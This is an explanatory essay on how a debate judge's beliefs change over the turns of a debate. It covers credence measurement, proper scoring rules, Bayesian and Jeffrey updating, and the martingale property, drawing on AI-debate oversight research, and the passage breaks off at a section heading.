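# How a judge's beliefs change over the turns of a debate

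## What a debate judge does and how belief is measured

A debate judge hears two speakers argue opposite sides of a question and decides which is right. Jurors do this, and so do the people and, lately, the language models that judge debates between AI systems. The judge usually knows less about the matter than the speakers, so her opinion rests largely on what they choose to tell her, and it shifts as each answers the other. Some researchers have worked out how a rational judge should revise her opinion during the debate, and others have recorded how real judges revise theirs.

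Suppose the debate is about whether Reno, Nevada, lies further west than Los Angeles. The judge has no map. Before anyone speaks, she thinks it unlikely, since Los Angeles is on the Pacific coast and Nevada is inland, and she writes down a probability of 0.2. The speaker for the claim first points out that the Californian coast runs south-east, not due south, which puts Los Angeles a long way east of San Francisco. She raises her probability to 0.5. The speaker against replies that Nevada is on California's eastern side and that Reno is beyond the Sierra Nevada mountains. She lowers it to 0.3. The first speaker answers that the state line near Reno follows the 120th meridian west, while Los Angeles lies close to the 118th, and she raises it to 0.8. The opponent ends by objecting that nobody has produced a map and that the other speaker may have the figures wrong, and she finishes at 0.7.

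Reno is further west by about a degree and a half of longitude. The second speech moved her away from the right answer even though nothing in it was false.

Each number she wrote is a credence, the probability she gave to the claim at that moment, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A turn is one speech by one speaker and a round is one turn by each side, so this debate had four turns and two rounds. She judged step by step, reporting a credence after every turn. Judges also worked step by step in the New York University debates described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), but they reported after each round. If she had reported only once, giving 0.7 after the last turn, that would have been an end-of-sequence judgment.

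Psychologists call it primacy when what a judge heard first has extra influence on her, and recency when what she heard last does. The effect of order depends on when judges report their beliefs. *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) found recency in mock jurors who reported after every item of evidence, but not in those who reported after whole sets.

The Reno debate was sequential, meaning that the second speaker in each round had heard the first. In a simultaneous round, neither side sees the other's current speech. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates of both kinds in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and point out that in sequential debates the last speaker can rebut the opponent's final argument without being rebutted. Simultaneous turns remove that advantage, but the judge still has to read one speech before the other, and in the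 paper's transcripts the same debater always came first.

To find out what the opponent contributes, experimenters also need a condition without one. Michael and colleagues set up a comparison called consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The experimenters assign the adviser to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably an easy baseline for debate to beat, because the adviser is wrong so often.

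### Four ways to ask a judge what she believes

Asking directly for a probability gives the most detail. Qiao and Lagnado gave participants a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, and asked for the probability of guilt, from 0 to 100%. They also asked how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if not. They could then compute the probability of guilt implied by each participant's own estimates and compare it with the probability the participant gave.

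Asking people what they believe may change what they believe. Qiao and Lagnado suspect that their extra questions helped participants reason more carefully. And if reporting after each item produces a recency effect that reporting only at the end does not, then a series of step-by-step credences is not simply a record of how a silent judge's beliefs change.

A confidence rating records how certain a judge is of a choice. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had human judges read debates between language models about short stories the judges had not seen, and give their answers as confidences between 5% and 95%. The judges were right 88% of the time overall. When the experimenters excluded judgments below 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. They could not have picked out these more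 reliable judgments if the judges had only chosen an answer. The scale does lose some information at its ends, since a judge who is practically certain can report no more than 95% and may look less confident than she is. Ratings in words or on a scale of one to seven lose more, because a rating such as "fairly confident" doesn't correspond to a particular probability.

Another measure is a forced choice between the two sides, often made once before the debate and once after it. It is easy to collect and doesn't require judges to understand probabilities, but it misses most changes in belief. In the Reno debate, it would record a single switch from no to yes without showing which speech caused it. It would also count a move from 0.45 to 0.55 as a change of side but miss a larger move from 0.1 to 0.45. Qiao and Lagnado cite an experiment by Maegherman and colleagues (2022) in which later evidence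 had extra influence on ratings of guilt but left conviction rates unchanged. A verdict also depends on how sure a juror must be to convict. A juror who puts the probability of guilt at 0.7 may properly acquit because the legal threshold is higher.

Language models allow a fourth method. To produce text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An experimenter can end the prompt where the next token should be "A" or "B", read off the two probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1. The experimenter can run a fresh copy of the model on the transcript up to any turn, so the measurement at turn two need not affect the one at turn three. Jurors can't be copied this way, so asking them at one turn may affect their later answers.

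However, the measured probability is for a word, so it can shift with the answers' labels or order. Kenton and colleagues found that their model judges often favoured one answer position, and did so more in debate than in the other conditions. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the last token mostly follows from the conclusion, so the probability can be near 0 or 1 even when the decision was close. Some companies also don't release these probabilities, and Kenton and colleagues could not get them for their debater model.

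In many experiments with model judges, including theirs, the judge reads the finished transcript and gives one answer. This is enough to measure accuracy, but it doesn't show how the judge's belief changed during the debate.

### Why a judge should say 0.7 when she believes 0.7

A judge who has nothing at stake may report a careless or flattering number. A scoring rule addresses this by scoring her based on the credence she stated and the true answer. The rule is strictly proper if stating exactly what she believes gives her a better expected score than any other report. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to weather forecasting, where Brier in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting dishonestly. McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

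Under the logarithmic score the judge receives the logarithm of the probability she gave to the answer that turned out to be right. In base 2, a judge who said 0.5 gets −1 whatever the truth is, and one who gave the right answer a probability of 1 gets 0, the maximum. Take a judge who believes the claim at 0.7 and is wondering what number q to state. She expects to score

0.7 × log₂ q + 0.3 × log₂(1 − q).

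| Stated credence | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Score she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.74 | −1.32 | −0.91 |
| 0.7 | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.88 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.92 |
| 0.9 | −0.15 | −3.32 | −1.10 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

The best entry is at 0.7. Setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which only q = 0.7 satisfies. The same step works for any other belief.

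Plausible alternatives can fail the test, such as scoring the judge by the probability she gave to the right answer. If she is 70% confident in one of two answers, she scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average by reporting honestly and 0.70 by claiming certainty, so she should exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn about such intuitively appealing but improper rules in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

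A proper scoring rule gives the judge little reason to think hard about the second decimal, because the average scores in the table change very little near the maximum. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 lowers the judge's score by only 0.04 on average. The rule also encourages honesty only for the credence that is scored. Michael and colleagues scored only the final credence, so a judge who planned to hear another round lost nothing directly by misstating their current credence.

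Different proper rules can also rank the same judges differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress. The other common rule, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). Lower is better, and the penalty can never exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic score has no lower limit. Imagine two judges who are each right 19 times in 20. One always gives her chosen answer a probability of 0.999, and the other always gives hers 0.8. The first has the better average Brier score (0.05 against 0.07), but the second has the better average logarithmic score (−0.42 against −0.50), because each of the first judge's mistakes scores almost −10.

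Both of these judges are badly calibrated. A judge is well calibrated if her stated credences match how often she is right, so about 70% of the claims to which she gives 0.7 should be true. The cautious judge and the reckless judge should both have said 0.95. But if half of all claims are true, a judge who always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and still useless. Gneiting and Raftery therefore pair calibration with sharpness, which is how close the forecasts are to the ends of the scale.

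Khan and colleagues take the lower Brier scores of judges in debate as a sign of better calibration than in consultancy, but a Brier score also falls when judges are right more often and with high confidence. Their plots of confidence against accuracy are more direct evidence of calibration, and they show that the debate judges were somewhat underconfident.

### Where the question comes from

Courts set the order of speeches long before anyone measured its effect, and the order differs between legal systems. In criminal trials in England and Wales, the defence may speak last before the verdict. In American federal trials, the government argues first, the defence responds, and the government gives a final rebuttal. Psychologists have tested whether the order matters to mock jurors since at least the 1950s, and Qiao and Lagnado list some experiments that found primacy and others that found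 recency.

Research on persuasion covered attitudes towards anything from a policy to a brand of car, and mostly compared people's attitudes before and after a message. In a smaller line of work, researchers asked people for repeated judgments as the information came in. Economists started with the speaker, who in their models wants a particular decision and chooses what to reveal. The listener knows this and allows for it.

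Computer scientists were the last to take up debate, because they wanted a way to train AI systems to give good answers to questions whose answers people cannot check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed setting two AI agents against each other. Both agents see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, so honest play wins. Irving et al. treat this claim as something to test in each setting, not as a theorem.

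Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge would favour Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again. She may feel able to decide after any of these turns, so Irving and colleagues want the debate to continue until one agent resigns because it no longer believes that another statement could change her mind.

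The full case for an answer is a large tree of points, objections and replies, and a debate follows a single path through it. The judge has to treat that path as evidence about the branches she never saw, because a strong opponent would have taken a better branch if there were one. Irving and colleagues show that an idealised debate, with perfect play and a judge limited to quick computations, can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists think that class is far larger than what such a judge could solve, or even check, alone.

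Their only experiment used a simple image classifier as judge. It saw a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debating agents chose which pixels to reveal. The result is weak evidence about human judges. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* (2024), the researchers noted that people tend to believe what they want to hear and that some are probably better judges than others. Kenton and colleagues recount that in the first trials with human debaters and judges, one or two turns of debate on reading-comprehension questions did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

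All these fields have produced models of a judge, and the models give different answers to three questions.

1. How much should each speech count? On the Bayesian model it depends on how much more probable the speech would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Economists add that a partisan would have found something favourable to say in either case, so the judge should ask why she is hearing this and not something stronger. Models that treat a debate as a graph of arguments attacking one another may use no quantities at all: an argument counts if it survives the attacks on it.
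2. Should the order matter? A Bayesian judge who hears the same evidence in a different order ends at the same credence. The belief-adjustment model of Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in which a judge starts from her current opinion and shifts it a little for each new item, predicts that real people won't. The story model of Pennington and Hastie has jurors fit the evidence into one coherent account, and it leaves little room for an effect of which side went first. Debates add a complication, since a rebuttal makes no sense before the argument it answers.
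3. When should the judge stop? One more turn may bring the decisive fact or only another hour of talk. In the holiday example the decision to stop belongs to the debaters. If it belongs to the judge, she needs some estimate of how far the next speech could still move her. A judge who stopped after the second turn of the Reno debate would have gone home at 0.3, on the wrong side of the question.

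## Adding up arguments turn by turn with Bayes' rule

A Bayesian judge weighs each speech by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the speech if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 4 favours the claim, a ratio of 1/4 counts just as strongly against it, and a ratio of 1 should not change the judge's belief.

Bayes' rule turns this number into a new credence. Write H for the claim and s for the speech. The probability that the claim is true and the judge hears s is P(H) × P(s | H). It is also P(s) × P(H | s). Setting these equal and dividing by P(s) gives

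P(H | s) = P(H) × P(s | H) / P(s).

The same formula holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing one version by the other gets rid of P(s), the overall probability of hearing exactly that speech, which nobody could estimate:

P(H | s) / P(not H | s) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(s | H) / P(s | not H)].

The odds for a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. A credence of 0.5 is odds of 1, and a credence of 0.8 is odds of 4. The judge multiplies her old odds by the likelihood ratio to get her new odds. To turn odds back into a credence, she divides the odds by one plus the odds.

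Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good calls the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence" and adds it to the initial log-odds to get the final log-odds. In the following four-turn debate, the judge starts undecided and the speeches have likelihood ratios of 4, 1/3, 2 and 1/2.

| Turn | Speaker | Likelihood ratio | Weight in bits | Log-odds afterwards | Odds afterwards | Credence |
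|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | For | 4 | +2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Against | 1/3 | −1.58 | 0.42 | 4/3 | 0.57 |
| 3 | For | 2 | +1.00 | 1.42 | 8/3 | 0.73 |
| 4 | Against | 1/2 | −1.00 | 0.42 | 4/3 | 0.57 |

Alan Turing used the same multiplication in codebreaking in 1941. When Good told him it was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, Turing said "I suppose so". The codebreakers measured weights of evidence in decibans (each about a third of a bit), and Good thinks one deciban is roughly the smallest weight that people can perceive. One deciban would move an undecided judge's probability from 0.50 to about 0.56.

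Good gives another reason for measuring evidence by the change in log-odds instead of the change in credence. Moving from 0.50 to 0.75 and moving from 0.75 to 1 are both changes of 0.25, but the first takes a likelihood ratio of 3 and the second takes an infinite one, because it leaves no doubt. An experimenter who compares two speeches by how many percentage points each moved the judge will therefore underrate the one given when the judge was already nearly sure.

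Judges need only the ratio between the probability that a speaker would use exactly these words if the claim is true and the probability if it is false. Both probabilities are minute. Good says that in legal cases they are often below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and that it must be easier to judge the ratio directly.

### Order, memory and double counting

Multiplication gives the same product in any order. If the judge hears the four speeches backwards, her credence goes from 0.50 to 0.33, 0.50, 0.25 and finally 0.57. At one point she leans clearly the other way, but her final credence is the same as before. Good suggests that people check their judgment by imagining that the evidence had arrived in a different order.

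The calculation also requires little memory. After turn three, the judge needs to remember only her credence of 0.73. Even if she forgot everything both speakers had said, updating on turn four would still lower her credence to 0.57.

Both results depend on the arguments being independent given the truth. That is, once we suppose that the claim is true, hearing one speech doesn't change the probability of hearing another, and the same goes if we suppose that it is false. Without independence, the judge has to work out the ratio for the second speech in the light of the first:

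P(s₂ | s₁, H) / P(s₂ | s₁, not H).

Suppose the speaker for the claim makes an argument with a ratio of 4, then repeats it in other words. The speaker was equally likely to repeat it whether or not the claim is true, so the repetition has a ratio of 1 and the judge's credence should stay at 0.80. If she counts it as a new argument, her odds rise from 4 to 16 and her credence rises to 0.94.

Partial overlap is harder to spot. Suppose two witnesses would each say a car was red with probability 0.8 if it was and 0.2 if it wasn't. The first says it was red, which raises the judge's probability from 0.50 to 0.80. But there is an even chance that the second witness is repeating the first. The probability that he agrees is then 0.9 if the car was red (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 0.6 if it wasn't (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). If he does agree, his likelihood ratio is 1.5 rather than 4, so the judge's probability should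 rise to 0.86.

Dependence can also make arguments worth more together than apart. In the Reno debate, a judge who knows no longitudes learns almost nothing from hearing only that Los Angeles lies near the 118th meridian, or only that Reno lies near the 120th, but the two figures together settle the question. She would miss this if she kept only her credence after each speech and forgot the figures.

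Good notes that the independence condition usually requires both the claim and its negation to be simple hypotheses, meaning that each fixes a definite probability for every possible piece of evidence. He gives the example of a fair die and a loaded one that shows a six a third of the time. Each six multiplies the odds that the die is loaded by 2, and each other number multiplies them by 4/5. The throws are independent under either hypothesis. But if the alternative is only that the die is loaded in some unknown way, the first few sixes suggest that the loading favours sixes, which makes another six more probable. The throws are then no longer independent given that the die is loaded.

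Most claims in debates are like the second die, because they can be false in many different ways. A defendant may be innocent because a witness mistook him for someone else or because someone framed him. If someone framed him and planted one item in his flat, a second planted item is not very surprising. A judge who treats the two items as independent will be too ready to convict. She could avoid the mistake by giving each story its own credence and updating them all, but then she has to keep track of more than one number from turn to turn.

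Good advises splitting the evidence into pieces and comparing different ways of reaching the same answer. A juror could estimate the odds of guilt given two pieces of evidence together, then estimate them again by taking the odds given one piece and multiplying by the ratio for the other. If the answers disagree, at least one of her judgments is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

### When the judge is unsure what she has learned

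So far the judge has known exactly what she learned, namely that the speaker said s. Often it is more natural for her to think about the fact behind the speech, and she may be unsure of that. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, proposed a rule for such cases. If a speech leaves the judge with a credence of x in some fact E, her new credence in the claim should be

x × P(H | E) + (1 − x) × P(H | not E).

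In the Reno debate, the judge gave the claim a probability of 0.3 before the speaker defending it cited the two longitudes. The claim is certainly true if those figures are right, and we assume that she would return to 0.3 if they are wrong. Her move to 0.8 then fits a credence of about 0.71 in the figures, since 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.3 ≈ 0.8. When the opponent objected that nobody had produced a map, she fell to 0.7, which fits a credence of about 0.57 in the figures.

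Jeffrey's rule applies only if the speech changes how likely the judge thinks E is without changing the judge's credence in the claim given E or given not E. An objection to the figures meets this condition. If the opponent had accepted the figures but argued that a larger longitude west doesn't mean further west, he would have been attacking the inference from E to the claim, and the rule would not apply.

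Jeffrey's rule seems to have a serious defect, because the order of the evidence can matter. Suppose a judge hears two speeches about the same fact, and one leaves her at 0.8 and the other at 0.6. If those probabilities are the inputs to the rule, she ends at whichever came last.

The effect is less obvious with two different facts. Carl Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, corrects a numerical example of Jeffrey's, recast here as a trial. The judge gives probability 0.3 to the defendant's car having been at the scene and 0.5 to his having lent it to his brother. She gives only 0.1 to both being true, because the brother lives far away. One witness leaves her at 0.5 on the car, and another leaves her at 0.5 on the loan.

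Her final credences depend on which testimony she hears first. If she hears about the loan first, that testimony changes nothing, because her credence in the loan is already 0.5. The testimony about the car then brings her credence in the car to 0.5, which lowers her credence in the loan to 0.45. If she hears about the car first, her credence is 0.5 in the car and 0.45 in the loan when the second witness speaks. He raises her credence in the loan back to 0.5, which lowers her credence in the car to 0.49.

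But the testimony about the loan had a different effect in each order. When the witness spoke first, he changed nobody's credence, so his testimony had a likelihood ratio of 1. When he spoke second, he raised the odds of the loan from 19/23 to 1, a likelihood ratio of about 1.21. A judge who reaches the same credence from two different starting points has received different evidence each time. According to Wagner, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap pointed out to Jeffrey in the late 1950s that a new credence reflects all the evidence so far, not just the latest.

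In 1978 Hartry Field separated the new evidence from the old by rewriting Jeffrey's rule so that its inputs depend only on the ratios of new odds to old. If the testimony about the loan has a ratio of 1.21 and the testimony about the car has a ratio of 7/3, the judge ends at 0.49 on the car and 0.50 on the loan, whichever she hears first. Wagner argued in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002) that this is the right way to represent identical learning, and that the worry about order was therefore unjustified.

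The ratio has to be of new odds to old odds. Jeffrey hoped to simplify Field's work by using the ratio of new credence to old credence, but this can produce impossible results. A speech that doubles a credence of 0.3 cannot also double a credence of 0.6, because a credence cannot exceed 1. Wagner shows that in Jeffrey's example, the credences at one step added up to 441/437, slightly more than 1.

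Daniel Garber raised another objection to Field's version in 1980. If an experience always supplies the same positive input, repeating it would drive the judge's credence towards 1, again by double counting. The ratio should reflect what the judge learns on this occasion given what she has already learned, and she usually learns nothing from hearing the same testimony a second time.

A judge's credence after each turn reflects that turn's speech and everything before it. To compare the effect of the same speech in an early and a late position, the experimenter should, for each position, convert the credences just before and after the speech to odds and divide the odds after it by the odds before it.

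### Arguments that bring no new facts

The most fundamental objection to this scheme is that many arguments contain no new information about the world. A speaker in the Reno debate might remind the judge that the Californian coast slants south-east and that Reno lies close to the Californian border. She may have known both facts but never put them together. Bayes' rule then appears to give her no reason to change her beliefs. An ideal Bayesian has already drawn every consequence of what she knows, so a debate over agreed facts would not change her beliefs at all.

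Philosophers of science have encountered another form of this difficulty. Einstein supported his theory of gravitation in 1915 by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' rule cannot account for this support. The evidence e was already certain, so P(e) = 1 and P(e | H) = 1 for the theory H, and the rule gives P(H | e) = P(H).

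In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber attributes the problem to an assumption about logic. He says Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that the theory implied the anomaly. Bayesians usually rule out such discoveries because they require a person's credences to be coherent, which means that nobody could draw up a set of bets, at odds she accepts, on which she would lose money however the world turned out. Anyone who gives a logical truth a credence below 1 would bet against it at some odds and be sure to lose, so a coherent person must be certain of every logical truth. Garber finds this absurd. He thinks that not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds.

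He agrees that old evidence should not change anyone's beliefs in one kind of case. If someone designed a theory to account for a known fact, and knew from the start that it would, the fit adds nothing to her confidence in the theory. A similar case is a prosecutor's account that fits every agreed fact because the prosecutor built it from those facts.

Good proposed that a person's probabilities may change while she thinks, without any new observation. In his standard example, a chess player studies a position and becomes more confident that White is winning, although no piece has moved and the rules already determine the result. This seems like the right description of a judge listening to an argument, but it gives her very little guidance on how much to change her probabilities.

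Garber makes this complaint precise with a judge who learns that H implies e and must make her credences coherent again. Suppose she gave 0.4 to H and 0.3 to H and e together. The two numbers must now be equal, but she can lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or set both to 0.5. Her credence in H may therefore fall, stay the same, or rise. Worse, in the case the theory was supposed to handle, she was already certain of e. Her credences then already satisfied the requirement, so learning of the implication changes nothing.

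His own solution is to let the judge treat "H implies e" as one more fact that she can be unsure about. He compares his approach to a pocket calculator rather than a robot that can reason about everything in science. The user enters only the sentences that matter to the problem, and the calculator doesn't analyze their internal structure. A possible state of the world is any assignment of true or false to those sentences. A judge who gives "H implies e" a credence of 0.3 is then coherent, because the sentence is false in some of these states and she could win a bet against it.

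Garber adds one condition to connect the sentence "A implies B" to its meaning. Whenever the judge is certain of both A and "A implies B", she must be certain of B. He proves that a coherent set of credences can satisfy this condition and still give every sentence of the form "A implies B" a credence strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

An argument from agreed facts can move a judge by Bayes' rule if she assigns a probability to whether those facts imply the claim. Suppose she gives the claim a probability of 0.5 and gives 0.3 to the sentence "the agreed facts imply the claim". If a speaker produces the derivation and she can check it, her probability for the claim rises to 1. If she somehow learned that no derivation exists, it would fall to (0.5 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.29, because the claim could still be true for other reasons.

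Philosophers have not settled whether this solves Glymour's problem. Colin Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style*, argues that approaches of this kind cannot solve it and that there is a classical Bayesian solution. Others tried to extend Garber's idea to theories that explain the evidence without strictly implying it, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that those extensions are either unsound or poorly motivated. A debate judge needs less than the philosophers of science wanted. She only has to be able to doubt coherently whether known facts have a certain consequence, and Garber's proof shows that she can. His conditions do not determine the 0.3, which is how likely she should think it is that a proof exists before she has seen one.

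Garrabrant and colleagues took up that question in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat credences in mathematical statements as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast, and a theorem prover slowly settles one statement after another. The credences meet the paper's criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If statements follow a pattern that a fast program could spot, their prices can't stay wrong indefinitely, because a trader could make unlimited profits by betting on the pattern. The market therefore comes to give high prices to whole families of theorems before anyone has proved them. If no fast program can find a pattern in the digits of π, the market gives each possible value of a far-off digit a probability of about 1/10.

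This is the best theory available of how credences should change through reasoning alone, but it guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow to be practical. The theory doesn't give a likelihood ratio for the third speech in a four-turn debate, so a human judge still has to estimate that from experience of how often convincing derivations turn out to be sound.

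### Why a judge cannot predict which way she will move

If the judge expects to be more confident after the next speech, she should be more confident now. This is the martingale property, and it follows from Bayes' rule in two lines. Call her present credence p, and let s stand for any speech she might hear next. Her credence after s will be p × P(s | H) / P(s), and she will hear s with probability P(s). Her average credence after the next turn is therefore the sum, over all possible speeches, of

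P(s) × p × P(s | H) / P(s) = p × P(s | H).

The probabilities P(s | H) add up to 1 over all possible speeches, so the total is p.

Suppose that an undecided judge expects a strong argument with probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, and a weak one otherwise. A strong argument has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.1, or 4, and would raise her belief from 0.50 to 0.80. A weak one has a ratio of 0.6/0.9, or 2/3, and would lower it to 0.40. She gives the strong argument a probability of 0.25 overall, so her expected belief after the argument is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50, the same as before, although a small drop is more likely than a large rise.

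Debate can still lead her to the truth. Her credence after the speech averages 0.56 if the claim is true and 0.44 if it is false. Someone who knew the answer could predict which way her credence would move on average, but she doesn't know it, so the two cases average out to her current credence of 0.5.

Turing noticed that if a claim is false, the average ratio in its favour is exactly 1. Here it is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. The odds for a false claim usually shrink, but now and then they jump. Good calculates how large these accidents can be when the total weight of evidence follows a bell curve. Suppose the evidence favours the truth by a factor of 40 in a typical case. About one time in six, the factor will be below 2.5. About one time in 740, the evidence will favour the wrong side by more than 100 to 1, which can leave a judge confident in the wrong answer even after doing all the arithmetic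 correctly.

### A test that does not need the right answers

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the martingale property to test whether people update rationally. An experimenter can run the test without knowing the truth or how strong each piece of evidence was.

They measure movement by squaring each change in credence and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an undecided judge and 0 for a certain one. For a Bayesian, the average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty. To see why, let p be her credence before a turn and q her credence after it. Subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement and simplify:

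(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

At the time of the turn, 2p − 1 is a fixed number, and p − q averages zero by the martingale property. So the whole expression averages zero at each turn, and so does its sum over a debate. Informally, a judge who keeps changing her mind should on average be learning something, and therefore becoming more certain.

Here are the figures for the four-turn debate, calculated before rounding.

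| Turn | Credence | Squared change | Fall in p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.80 to 0.57 | 0.052 | −0.085 |
| 3 | 0.57 to 0.73 | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.73 to 0.57 | 0.024 | −0.047 |
| Total | | 0.191 | 0.005 |

The judge applied Bayes' rule correctly at every turn, but her beliefs moved a great deal and she ended almost as uncertain as she began. This is possible because the equality holds only on average over all the debates she might have heard, and in this one the arguments nearly cancelled.

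Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the balance with a smaller example. A person starts at 0.5 and receives two independent signals, each of which is right three times in four. With probability 3/8 the signals conflict, and she ends back at 0.5 with a movement of 0.125 and no fall in uncertainty. With probability 5/8 they agree, and she ends at 0.1 or 0.9 with a movement of 0.085 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.16. Averaged over both cases, movement and fall are 0.1 each. Someone who saw only the case where the signals conflict would wrongly think she was fickle.

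A single path can be suspicious if its total movement is large enough. Movement can't be negative and averages at most 0.25 for a rational judge who starts at 0.5, so it can reach 5 no more than one time in twenty. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the true one-in-twenty cutoff is below 2.07, and their numerical work suggests about 1.31. The judge in the example would have to keep swinging between 0.57 and 0.80 for about 25 turns to reach 1.31. But no single path has too little movement to be rational. A judge might rationally go from 0.50 to 1 in fifty steps of 0.01, with a total movement of 0.005, if at each step she was waiting for a fatal objection that never came.

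Over many debates, though, the lucky and unlucky paths average out. In the two-signal example, the gap between movement and fall in uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If a group of judges moved 20% too much, the average gap would be 0.02, which would be two standard errors from zero after about 94 debates. Augenblick and Rabin advise using such an average only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take about 16 debates like the one in the table.

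The researchers applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified, and people whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to do the same on others. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, movement and gains in certainty were close to equal once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. The same property underlies the Martingale Score, a test for language models.

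A judge's beliefs can move too much because she overreacts to new evidence or gives too little weight to what she believed before, and they can move too little for the opposite reasons. Careless reporting also adds movement, so a judge who names a slightly different number each time will seem to be overreacting. However, Augenblick and Rabin find that small errors and rounding hardly matter.

The choice of questions can also skew the test's results. The theorem assumes that the judge's starting credence matches how often such claims are true. If an experimenter picks questions like the one about Reno because their answers surprise people, even a perfect reasoner will start too confident and then move back towards 0.5 more often than she expected.

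The test also cannot detect an error in the judge's next move when she is at exactly 0.5, because the factor 2p − 1 is then zero. In the table, the movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal at turn one, and they would still have been equal if she had jumped to 0.99. Many debates start at or near 0.5, so the test is of little use for checking her response to the opening speech.

However, the martingale property allows other tests, since a rational judge's next change in belief must average zero whatever she knows beforehand, and in a debate she always knows who will speak next. In the example, every speech moved her towards the side that gave it, by 0.21 on average. That can happen in one debate, but over many debates the average move towards the speaker should be zero. A judge who regularly moves towards the speaker has failed to allow for the fact that he was always going to argue for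 his own side.

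## Discounting speakers who argue only one side

A judge can infer something about what other arguments a partisan had from what he says. Suppose the speaker for a claim has a strong argument with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, and he always uses it if he has it. An undecided judge who hears it multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3, and her credence rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If he speaks without using it, she multiplies her odds by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, and her credence falls from 0.50 to 0.125.

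The judge's credence falls further when the speaker doesn't make the argument than it rises when the speaker does, because a speaker whose side is right would nearly always have it. Her expected credence is still 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.50, as the martingale property requires.

Now suppose the speaker may also have a weak argument, with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, and that he uses it only when he lacks the strong one. Taken at face value, the weak argument has a ratio of 1.6 and would raise the judge's credence to 0.62. But the probability that he uses it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if the claim is true and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 if it is false, so her credence should fall to 0.19. Using the weak argument still helps him, because if he had said nothing, she would have concluded that he had neither argument and lowered her credence to 0.05.

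A judge who took a one-sided speaker's arguments at face value would move towards his position whenever he found anything to say. To avoid this, she needs some idea of how good the arguments for a true claim ought to be. If she knows nothing about the subject, she may not recognise a weak argument, and any numbers she uses, such as 0.9 and 0.3, are guesses.

### Weak arguments that backfire

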